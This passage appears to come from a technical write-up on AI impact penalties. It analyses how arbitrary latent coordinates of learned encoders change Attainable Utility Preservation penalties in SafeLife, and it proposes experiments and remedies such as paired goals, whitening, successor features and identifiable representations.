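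Researchers can test whether seeds give different latent axes using only the encoders, by feeding the same screens to all ten and correlating their outputs. If the encoders have learned the same feature and chance sets its sign, the correlations will be close to 1 or −1. With five encoders of each sign, 20 of the 45 pairs would correlate positively and 25 negatively. The probability that all ten have the same sign is 1 in 512, so the experiment would almost certainly include both signs.

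### Comparing the profiles

Because the scale of an encoder is partly arbitrary, a comparison of profiles should start with the order of the penalties. Spearman's rank correlation does this. If $d_k$ is the difference between the ranks that two profiles give to pair $k$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if two profiles put the actions in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. But most actions in SafeLife are harmless moves whose order hardly matters, so it is also necessary to check whether the profiles agree on the most penalized actions, for example by counting how many of the top 100 they share.

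The table uses invented numbers to show why neither measure is enough by itself. Each column is a different encoder's profile over eight actions, and the last three rows summarize that profile.

| Action | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy a large green pattern | 20 | 60 | 21 | 6 | 8 |
| Destroy a small green pattern | 12 | 36 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Remove a red cell | 6 | 18 | 1 | 20 | 6 |
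| Create a grey cell | 5 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Push a crate | 4 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Step left | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Step up | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Step right | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| *Rank correlation with A* | – | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Top two actions shared with A* | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Large-pattern penalty ÷ median penalty* | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Encoder B's penalties are three times encoder A's, so dividing $\lambda$ by three for B would make the two equivalent. Encoder C's penalties have a low rank correlation with A's only because C orders the harmless actions differently. Both A and C give by far the highest penalties to destroying green patterns, so the seed would matter little for side effects.

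Encoder D has a high rank correlation with A and would pass a test based only on that correlation. Yet it gives its highest penalties to the actions the task requires and much lower ones to destroying green patterns, so an agent trained with D would have reason to avoid its task.

Encoder E ranks every action as A does, but its penalty for destroying the large pattern is only 1.8 times the median, compared with 4.4 times under A. Raising $\lambda$ to restore that penalty would also increase the penalty for every step. A reversed sign could reduce the relative penalty in this way, as it did with the vase, so the comparison should include the penalties' relative size as well as their order.

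### Separating the encoder from the Q-function

Having several Q-functions for each encoder makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from each. First divide every profile by its median, so that a difference in overall scale does not count. Then, for one state-action pair, let $\hat\sigma_Q^2$ be the variance among Q-functions that share an encoder, averaged over the encoders. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the encoders' average penalties. With $J$ Q-functions per encoder, the estimated variance due to the encoder is

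$$\hat\sigma_E^2 = S^2-\frac{\hat\sigma_Q^2}{J}.$$

The subtraction is necessary because the averages would differ somewhat even if every encoder were the same.

In another invented example, three encoders have two Q-functions each, and all penalties are already on a common scale. The penalties for destroying a pattern are 20 and 18 for the first encoder, 19 and 21 for the second, and 3 and 5 for the third. The variance within each encoder is 2. The encoder averages are 19, 20 and 4, which have a variance of 80.3, so the encoder variance is 80.3 − 2/2 = 79.3. The encoder accounts for about 98% of the total variance, and training a better Q-function would not make the third encoder's penalty protect the pattern.

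Now suppose the same three encoders give 20 and 3, 19 and 5, and 18 and 4. Their averages are nearly equal, but the variance within encoders is 113.5. The estimated encoder variance is negative, which in practice means zero. The auxiliary goal would then be much the same in every run, and the designers should concentrate on learning its values more accurately.

Averaging penalties does not cancel the errors in the Q-functions, because errors of either sign count as penalties. If an action truly makes no difference and the error in the estimated difference is normal with standard deviation 1, the average penalty is about 0.8, however many Q-functions are used. Averaging the Q-values before taking the absolute difference gives a better estimate of an encoder's true profile.

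### Controls

Retraining only the Q-function for one encoder shows how much profiles differ when the auxiliary goal is identical. Without this baseline, a rank correlation of 0.6 between two encoders is hard to interpret. If two Q-functions for the same encoder give profiles that also correlate at 0.6, there is no sign that the encoders differ, but if their profiles correlate at 0.95, the encoders probably do differ.

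A more direct control is to multiply one encoder's output by −1 and train new Q-functions on the result. Any difference between the two versions' profiles beyond the baseline comes from the arbitrary sign. This would test in SafeLife what the vase example shows on paper, even if all ten encoders learned the same feature. For an encoder with several axes, researchers can rotate the code by a known angle and keep the random weights fixed.

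Another useful check would be to double the encoder's output, which should double every penalty exactly and leave their order unchanged. If the order changes by more than the baseline, the learning algorithm is sensitive to the scale of the reward, and some of the variation between encoders may come from that.

Large networks can't provide exact action values, so the last control is a small gridworld. The shutdown level in the original AUP experiments has about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*. Researchers can draw each state as an image, train several encoders on the images, and use each encoder's output as a reward. They can then find $Q^*$ by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the equation for $Q^*$ to every state and action. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.97$ about 450 rounds reduce it a millionfold. Any remaining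 difference between two profiles must come from the encoders.

Value iteration is better here than the Q-learning used in the original experiments. Turner had the agent explore at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly follow its current AUP policy for another 2,000, so the estimates were probably worse for states it rarely visited. In a gridworld, researchers can also compute the best policy under each penalty exactly to find out whether different profiles lead to different behaviour.

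The gridworld can show that encoders can produce different penalties, but not how often this happens in SafeLife. An encoder for the gridworld's 19 states trains on every state many times, while a SafeLife encoder trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible screens. Two SafeLife encoders may differ most in situations that neither was trained on.

### Cost

Comparing profiles does not require training any agent on the task, which is the longest stage. Turner and colleagues report that a complete AUP run takes about 8 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) and that training an ordinary agent for five million steps takes 6. At that rate, the final stage's 3.9 million steps take at least 4.7 hours, leaving at most 3.3 for everything before it. The version with a random projection needs no encoder and takes 7.5 hours, so the encoder probably takes about half an hour and the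 auxiliary Q-function up to 2.8 hours.

On these estimates, ten encoders with five Q-functions each would take about 145 GPU-hours on 2020 hardware, compared with 400 for 50 complete runs. The sign-reversal control would add about 14 hours for five more Q-functions. With a very small budget, it would be best to run this control first, because one encoder with five Q-functions for each sign would take less than 30 hours.

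Researchers would need to train agents on the task only if the profiles differed. They could then choose the two encoders whose profiles differ most and train several agents with each, using the same levels and the same seeds. If the two groups caused similar amounts of damage, the differences in penalty would be too small to matter at that value of $\lambda$, at least on those levels.

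## Ways to make the penalty independent of arbitrary coordinates

Designers can draw auxiliary goals so that equivalent encoders give the same penalty, replace coordinates with quantities that don't depend on them, or train an encoder whose axes the data determine. Few of these remedies have been tested in impact penalties. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used random goals, each as likely as its opposite, and in SafeLife they tried penalizing differences from the initial state. The SafeLife experiments did not test the other remedies, which are proposals that follow from the mathematics.

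### Drawing goals differently

The cheapest remedy for SafeLife's single axis is to use both the encoder's output and its negative as auxiliary goals. If training reverses the axis, the two goals merely swap places. In the room with the vase and the lamp, the penalty for smashing the vase is 20 under $v$ and 2 under $-v$, so the average is

$$\frac{20+2}{2}=11$$

whichever sign training produces. A single goal also gives 11 on average over many training runs, but the penalty in any one run is either 20 or 2.

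The pair measures how far an action moves each end of the range of outcomes. After a no-op, an agent that may randomize can achieve any discounted total of $v$ between −8 and 10. After smashing the vase, the only possible total is −10, so the top of the range has fallen by 20 and the bottom by 2.

Pairing each goal with its negative makes the penalty independent of the axis's sign, but it still depends on the axis's direction. If the axis lies at an angle $\theta$ to the vase feature, the average penalty over the pair is $11|\cos\theta|$, which is 7.8 at 45 degrees and zero if the axis follows the lamp alone. The negative goal also needs its own Q-network, which by the earlier estimates adds at most 2.8 GPU-hours to an eight-hour run.

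With several axes, designers can draw the weights from standard normals instead of SafeLife's range from 0 to 1, so that no rotation or reflection of the code changes the expected penalty (8.8 in the example). The penalty still varies between draws, and pairing each draw with its negative reduces this variation slightly. If $w$ is the weight on $v$, a pair averages $11|w|$. The average over 15 pairs has a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 2.0 for 30 independent goals, which need the same number of networks. Thirty goals may be too many for SafeLife, where the agent already lost most of its task reward when the number of goals rose from two to four.

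Differences in scale between axes remain. Whitening removes them by shifting the code to mean zero and multiplying it by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$u=\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(E(s)-\mu\big).$$

The coordinates of $u$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If a second encoder outputs $A\,E(s)$ for some invertible matrix $A$, its whitened code differs from $u$ only by a rotation or reflection. Whitening followed by normally distributed weights therefore gives the same expected penalty after any invertible linear change of the code, so even a linear autoencoder without a prior would be usable.

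However, whitening makes the penalty depend on which screens the designers use to estimate $\Sigma$. If the vase is intact in half of them, $v$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty for smashing it stays at 20. If the vase is intact in 99% of them, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and dividing by it raises the penalty to about 100. Designers may want a high penalty for rare damage, but its size depends on how often random play breaks vases. Whitening also magnifies axes that carry mostly noise, so designers would have to drop unused axes first.

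None of these steps helps if the encoder has left out the vase. Designers can guard against this by training several encoders and averaging their penalties. With $K$ independently trained encoders and $n$ randomly weighted goals for each, the variance of the average penalty is

$$\frac1K\left(\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(P_1\mid e)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[P_1\mid e]\big)\right).$$

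Adding encoders reduces both terms, but adding goals does not. In the earlier example, half of all encoders gave a penalty of 20 for some damage and half gave 0. The standard deviation of the average penalty is 10 with one encoder and 4.5 with five, and the chance that all five miss the damage is 1 in 32. Each additional encoder takes about 3.3 GPU-hours, including the time for its Q-network. Designers have to average the penalties rather than the Q-values, because the Q-values of encoders with opposite signs could cancel.

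Averaging does not correct an error that all the encoders share. Suppose the designers would want a penalty of $p^*$ for some damage, while encoders give $\mu$ on average with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the average over $K$ encoders is

$$(\mu-p^*)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K},$$

and only the second term shrinks. If nine encoders in ten ignore the vase and the tenth gives a penalty of 20, averaging more of them leads ever more reliably to a penalty of 2. In SafeLife, one source of shared error could be the shrunken grey screens, which may hide the difference between green and red cells from every encoder. Selecting encoders by their agreement with one another has the same weakness.

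### The largest penalty over all directions

Instead of drawing directions at random, designers can take the worst one. Let $Q^*_w$ be the optimal action value when the reward is $w\cdot E(s)$, and define

$$P_{\max}(s,a)=\max_{\|w\|=1}\big|Q^*_w(s,a)-Q^*_w(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Rotating or reflecting the code only rearranges the unit vectors, so the maximum over them stays the same. In the example, smashing the vase gives a maximum of 20 however the axes are oriented, because some unit vector always points along $v$. Warps and missing features still matter, as do differences in scale unless the designers whiten the code.

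After each action, the agent can still achieve some set of discounted feature totals. $P_{\max}$ is the Hausdorff distance between the sets for the action and the no-op, meaning the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For the vase, the sets are the interval from −8 to 10 and the single point −10, so $P_{\max}$ is 20.

The main drawback is that the agent needs optimal values for every direction. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work in which a single network generalized across goals, which could replace SafeLife's separate networks. Even with perfect values, the maximum can be hard to find because $Q^*_w(s,a)$ is convex in $w$, and the difference between two convex functions can have many local maxima.

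Predicting values for many rewards at once also has a theoretical limit. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, study forward-backward representations, which aim to provide a good policy for any reward after one round of training. They prove that in a finite environment such a representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, the errors in the predicted optimal values are arbitrarily large for some rewards. The directions in a small latent space are a tiny subset of all rewards, so the theorem doesn't rule out accurate values for them.

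A maximum is nonetheless unusually sensitive to errors, because it depends only on the direction with the largest estimated difference, whether or not that difference is real. With eight independent standard normal errors, the average absolute error is about 0.8, but the largest exceeds 1.7 about half the time. A penalty based on the maximum could therefore discourage nearly every action except the no-op.

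### The change in expected features

The search over directions becomes unnecessary if the agent's later behaviour is fixed. For a policy $\pi$, the successor features of an action are the discounted totals of the latent coordinates that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k E(s_{k+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi\Big].$$

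The reward $w\cdot E$ then has the action value $w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$, and the largest difference over unit directions is simply a length:

$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\big|w\cdot\big(\psi^\pi(s,a)-\psi^\pi(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|=\big\|\psi^\pi(s,a)-\psi^\pi(s,\varnothing)\big\|.$$

A single network can learn all of $\psi^\pi$, and rotations and reflections leave the length unchanged. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a related result for planning. If a learned code is a rotation of the true state, and the costs in a planning problem stay the same under rotation, then planning with the code gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning with the true state. A cost that depends on only one coordinate changes under rotation, so the result doesn't cover it.

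However, fixing the policy discards the feature of AUP that separates permanent changes from temporary ones. The table compares smashing the vase with switching off a lamp that was on. The random policy smashes the vase with probability one half at each step and sets the lamp on or off at random.

| Penalty | Smash the vase | Switch the lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| $P_{\max}$ (best policy for each direction) | 20 | 2 |
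| Successor features, then do nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Successor features, then act at random | 3.6 | 2 |

An agent that does nothing afterwards never switches the lamp back on, so the penalty treats switching off the lamp like breaking the vase. An agent that acts at random would soon have broken the vase anyway, so breaking it now makes little difference. Designers could use several policies, but they would then need to choose policies that take care of things they had not thought to list.

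*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) partly supports this approach. It trains a network to predict how each possible first action changes the discounted features, relative to the average over all actions. Subtracting the prediction for the no-op from the prediction for another action gives the vector whose length the penalty uses. For training, the paper restarts a simulator from the same state once for each action, with the same random numbers and later actions each time, so that everything the first action doesn't affect cancels out.

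They tested the method on four simulated systems, adding 64 dimensions of irrelevant motion to the observations. Their error measure is 1 for a model that always predicts no effect. The error was 0.000007 for a pole on a cart, 0.04 for a jointed arm, 0.45 for a running cheetah and 1.05 for a walker. A conventional model of the same size, which predicted the future rather than effects, had errors above 1 on all four. Learning effects directly is much better in simple systems, but a penalty based on the walker's predictions would be mostly error.

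Chen and colleagues did not study impact penalties or changes of latent axes. They used the observed coordinates as features, and their forecasts covered only 12 steps under a fixed random policy, which is too short to show much of the difference between a temporary change and a permanent one. The method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. SafeLife could probably do this, but each training state would require nine simulations, one for each action including the no-op.

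### Distances measured through the images

Lengths in latent space survive a rotation but not a warp. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, avoid this by measuring distances through the decoder. Draw a curve $z(t)$ between the codes of two images, decode every point on it, and add up how much the image changes along the way:

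$$\text{length}=\int \big\|J(z(t))\,\dot z(t)\big\|\,dt,$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian and $\dot z$ is the curve's velocity. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such curve. In an equivalent model with codes $T(z)$, the transformed curve decodes to the same sequence of images and therefore has the same length. The distance is identifiable even if no coordinate is.

The proof requires a smooth decoder, a closed and bounded latent space, and different images for different codes. A small step in any latent direction must also change the image, and all the decoders being compared must produce the same set of images. A standard VAE may give the same image for different codes. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line distances between codes can be identifiable only if the surface formed by the decoded images has no curvature. Rotations therefore leave the length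 of a change in successor features the same, but the nonlinear changes that a flexible decoder may allow can alter it.

To test the theory, they trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They measured how much each distance varied by dividing its standard deviation across models by its mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones for handwritten digits with a suitable decoder and for photographs of faces with an ordinary one. For the faces, both kinds of distance varied by only a few per cent.

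Designers can turn a distance into an auxiliary goal by rewarding closeness to a reference screen, which they can draw at random from the stored screens. In the vase room, let the reward be minus the distance $|v-v_0|+|l-l_0|$ to a reference with values $v_0$ and $l_0$. The penalty for smashing the vase is then 20 if the vase is intact in the reference and 2 if it is broken. If a fraction $p$ of the stored screens show an intact vase, the average penalty is $20p+2(1-p)$, or 19.8 for $p=0.99$. The penalty now depends on how often the vase is intact in the stored screens instead of on the encoder's arbitrary sign.

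The designers still have to choose how to measure a change in an image. SafeLife's view is centred on the agent, so a single step shifts everything on the screen and may change more pixels than destroying a pattern does. Geodesic distances also take a lot of computation, because each one requires an iterative search and the auxiliary agent would need a new reward at each of its million training steps.

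Two existing penalties avoid latent coordinates altogether. One, a SafeLife baseline, penalized differences from the initial state and treated moving a crate much like wedging it permanently into a corner. AUP would distinguish these two outcomes if it used the same distance as an auxiliary goal. The other, a reachability penalty, also distinguishes them, but Turner and colleagues note that estimating it naively takes computation proportional to the square of the number of states.

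### Mixture priors and auxiliary variables

The remaining remedies are meant to make the axes themselves identifiable. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's two conditions imply that restricting either the allowed priors or the allowed decoders can help.

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) use a mixture of normal distributions as the prior and a piecewise affine decoder, made of flat pieces joined together. Networks with the common ReLU activation have this form. Under a further condition on the decoder, the data determine the latent distribution and the decoder up to an invertible matrix and a shift, so no nonlinear mixing remains. The standard normal prior is the special case with one component, and because it is fixed, only rotations and reflections remain. The theorem does not cover SafeLife's autoencoder, because it uses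 a curved activation called ELU.

Stronger assumptions about the mixture leave only the order, scale and shift of the axes undetermined. Suppose the mixture has two components and two coordinates that are independent within each component, with variances 1 and 1 in the first component and 1 and 4 in the second. A 45-degree rotation doesn't affect the spread of the first component, but it creates a covariance of 1.5 in the second. A model that requires independence within each component therefore excludes the rotation. This argument applies only if the screens come from clusters whose shapes differ in this way, which nobody has checked for SafeLife.

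The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues replaces the hidden clusters with an observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label or time. According to Kivva and colleagues, the latent coordinates must be independent once this variable is known, and the variable must have at least one more value than there are latent axes. SafeLife's level number could serve as this variable, and its eight values would allow up to seven axes. The original iVAE theorem identifies the decoder only up to a nonlinear transformation, and that transformation may still change the penalty.

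### Temporal structure

Consecutive observations also provide information about the axes. LeJEPA, which Klindt and colleagues analyse, trains an encoder without a decoder by making the codes of consecutive observations similar while keeping the overall distribution of codes standard normal. Suppose the true state is also standard normal, and each of its coordinates has correlation $\rho$ with its own value one step earlier. A linear function of the state then has correlation $\rho$ between steps, a purely quadratic one $\rho^2$ and a purely cubic one $\rho^3$. For $\rho=0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Since similar codes require high correlation, the best encoder is linear in the true state and recovers it up to a rotation or reflection.

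Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the result to an agent that acts. They assume the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus normal noise. Under two conditions, the data then determine both the state and its response to actions, up to one common rotation or reflection. First, the least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than any nonlinear function of the state. This holds if the predictable shares of variance range from 0.85 to 0.9, because $0.85>0.9^2=0.81$, but would fail if the lowest share were 0.7. Second, the data must include enough variation in the actions taken in each state. If some actions are rare, a model can predict its training data well and still be badly wrong about what those actions would do, and an impact penalty depends on predicting those effects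 correctly.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the remaining rotation by looking at which observed variables each latent affects. Suppose brightness affects all 100 pixels of a small screen and the number of walls affects only 30, which makes 130 dependencies between latents and pixels. If we rotate the two latents by 45 degrees, each new one affects all 100 pixels, for a total of 200. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies therefore recovers the original latents, up to order and sign, when no two latents affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects don't cancel systematically. DSReg needs no retraining because it estimates the dependencies from stored observations and rotates the trained model's latents.

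In tests on simulated and rendered data, DSReg recovered individual latents about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When two latents affected the same variables, it recovered only the plane containing both. This could be a problem in SafeLife, where the view follows the agent. Almost any object can appear almost anywhere on the screen, so many latents may affect every pixel in some situation.

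The temporal theorems also fit poorly with the purpose of an impact penalty. They assume that the distribution of states does not change over time. In Klindt and colleagues' model, the effect of any disturbance fades by a factor of $\rho$ at each step, but the effect of permanently breaking a vase does not fade.

### The agent's own actions

An agent's actions can identify axes because most actions affect only part of the world. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, compare each action with the no-op, as AUP does. If action $a$ affects only the factor $s_j$, everything else cancels from the ratio of the probabilities of the next screen $x'$:

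$$\frac{p(x'\mid x,a)}{p(x'\mid x,\varnothing)}=\frac{p(s_j'\mid s,a)}{p(s_j'\mid s,\varnothing)}.$$

In the vase room, the ratio for smashing the vase depends only on $v$, and the ratio for using the lamp switch depends only on $l$. On rotated axes, either action would change both coordinates. Training an encoder so that each action affects as few axes as possible therefore separates the vase from the lamp.

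The theorem requires every factor to respond to some action, the screen to show the full state, and the learned effect of each action to involve at most one latent axis. It identifies the factors up to their order and an invertible warp of each, which may reverse its sign. *IADD-TR* (2026) reaches the same result for latent coordinates under different conditions on how actions affect the state. *World Action Verifier* (2026) restates an earlier theorem that leaves the same ambiguity and relies on sparse dependencies among latents over time and sparse action effects.

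Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested their method on images from three small grid environments, with five seeds each. It separated the controllable factors better than the alternatives did. In the hardest environment, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the axes explained on average 57% of the variance in their matching factors. The method did not recover the door's vertical position, which no action can change.

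The method ignores what the agent can't affect within one step, so it may miss delayed effects that matter for an impact penalty. In SafeLife, a disturbance can spread and destroy a distant pattern many steps later. No single action changes that pattern immediately, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the pattern will have an axis.

### What identifiable axes leave open

Kori and Russo (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that the right standard of identifiability is the one that preserves the reasoning a model must support. For AUP, equivalent encoders should therefore give the same penalties, up to a common factor that $\lambda$ can absorb. None of these theorems guarantees this for a penalty based on one coordinate, because they all leave the coordinate's sign undetermined.

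Even if every training run produces an axis that follows only the vase, the penalty for smashing the vase is either 20 or 2, depending on the axis's sign. Averaging the penalties under the axis and its negative fixes this penalty at 11, but a warp of the axis can still change others. In the earlier example, a chipped vase is at position $h$ on the axis. The penalty for chipping is $10(1-h)$ under the axis and, if a chipped vase can still be smashed, $1-h$ under its negative. The average is $5.5(1-h)$, so a warp that moves $h$ from 0.8 to $-0.8$ raises the penalty from 1.1 to 9.9.

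Designers can remove the warp by replacing each code with its percentile among a fixed set of screens, since an increasing warp preserves the order of the codes. If they also give every axis and its negative equal weight, the order and signs of the axes no longer affect the penalty. The penalty then depends only on the environment and the data, provided the conditions for identifying the factors from actions hold. It needs two Q-networks per axis.

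With percentiles, the penalty depends on the frequencies in the data instead of the arbitrary warp. Suppose 90% of screens show an intact vase, 5% a chipped one and 5% a broken one. If we count half of any ties, the percentiles are 0.55, 0.075 and 0.025. Under the positive goal, chipping the vase then gets about 90% of the penalty for breaking it, because chipped vases are rare.

A reproducible axis can still be useless. Designers could fix the sign by convention, for example by making brighter screens score higher, but if intact vases are darker, the penalty for smashing one would be 2 in every run. An identifiable encoder whose only axis tracks the lamp would always give a penalty of zero for smashing a vase. Reproducibility makes such failures easier to find, because designers can test one encoder on known kinds of damage and expect the next to behave the same way.
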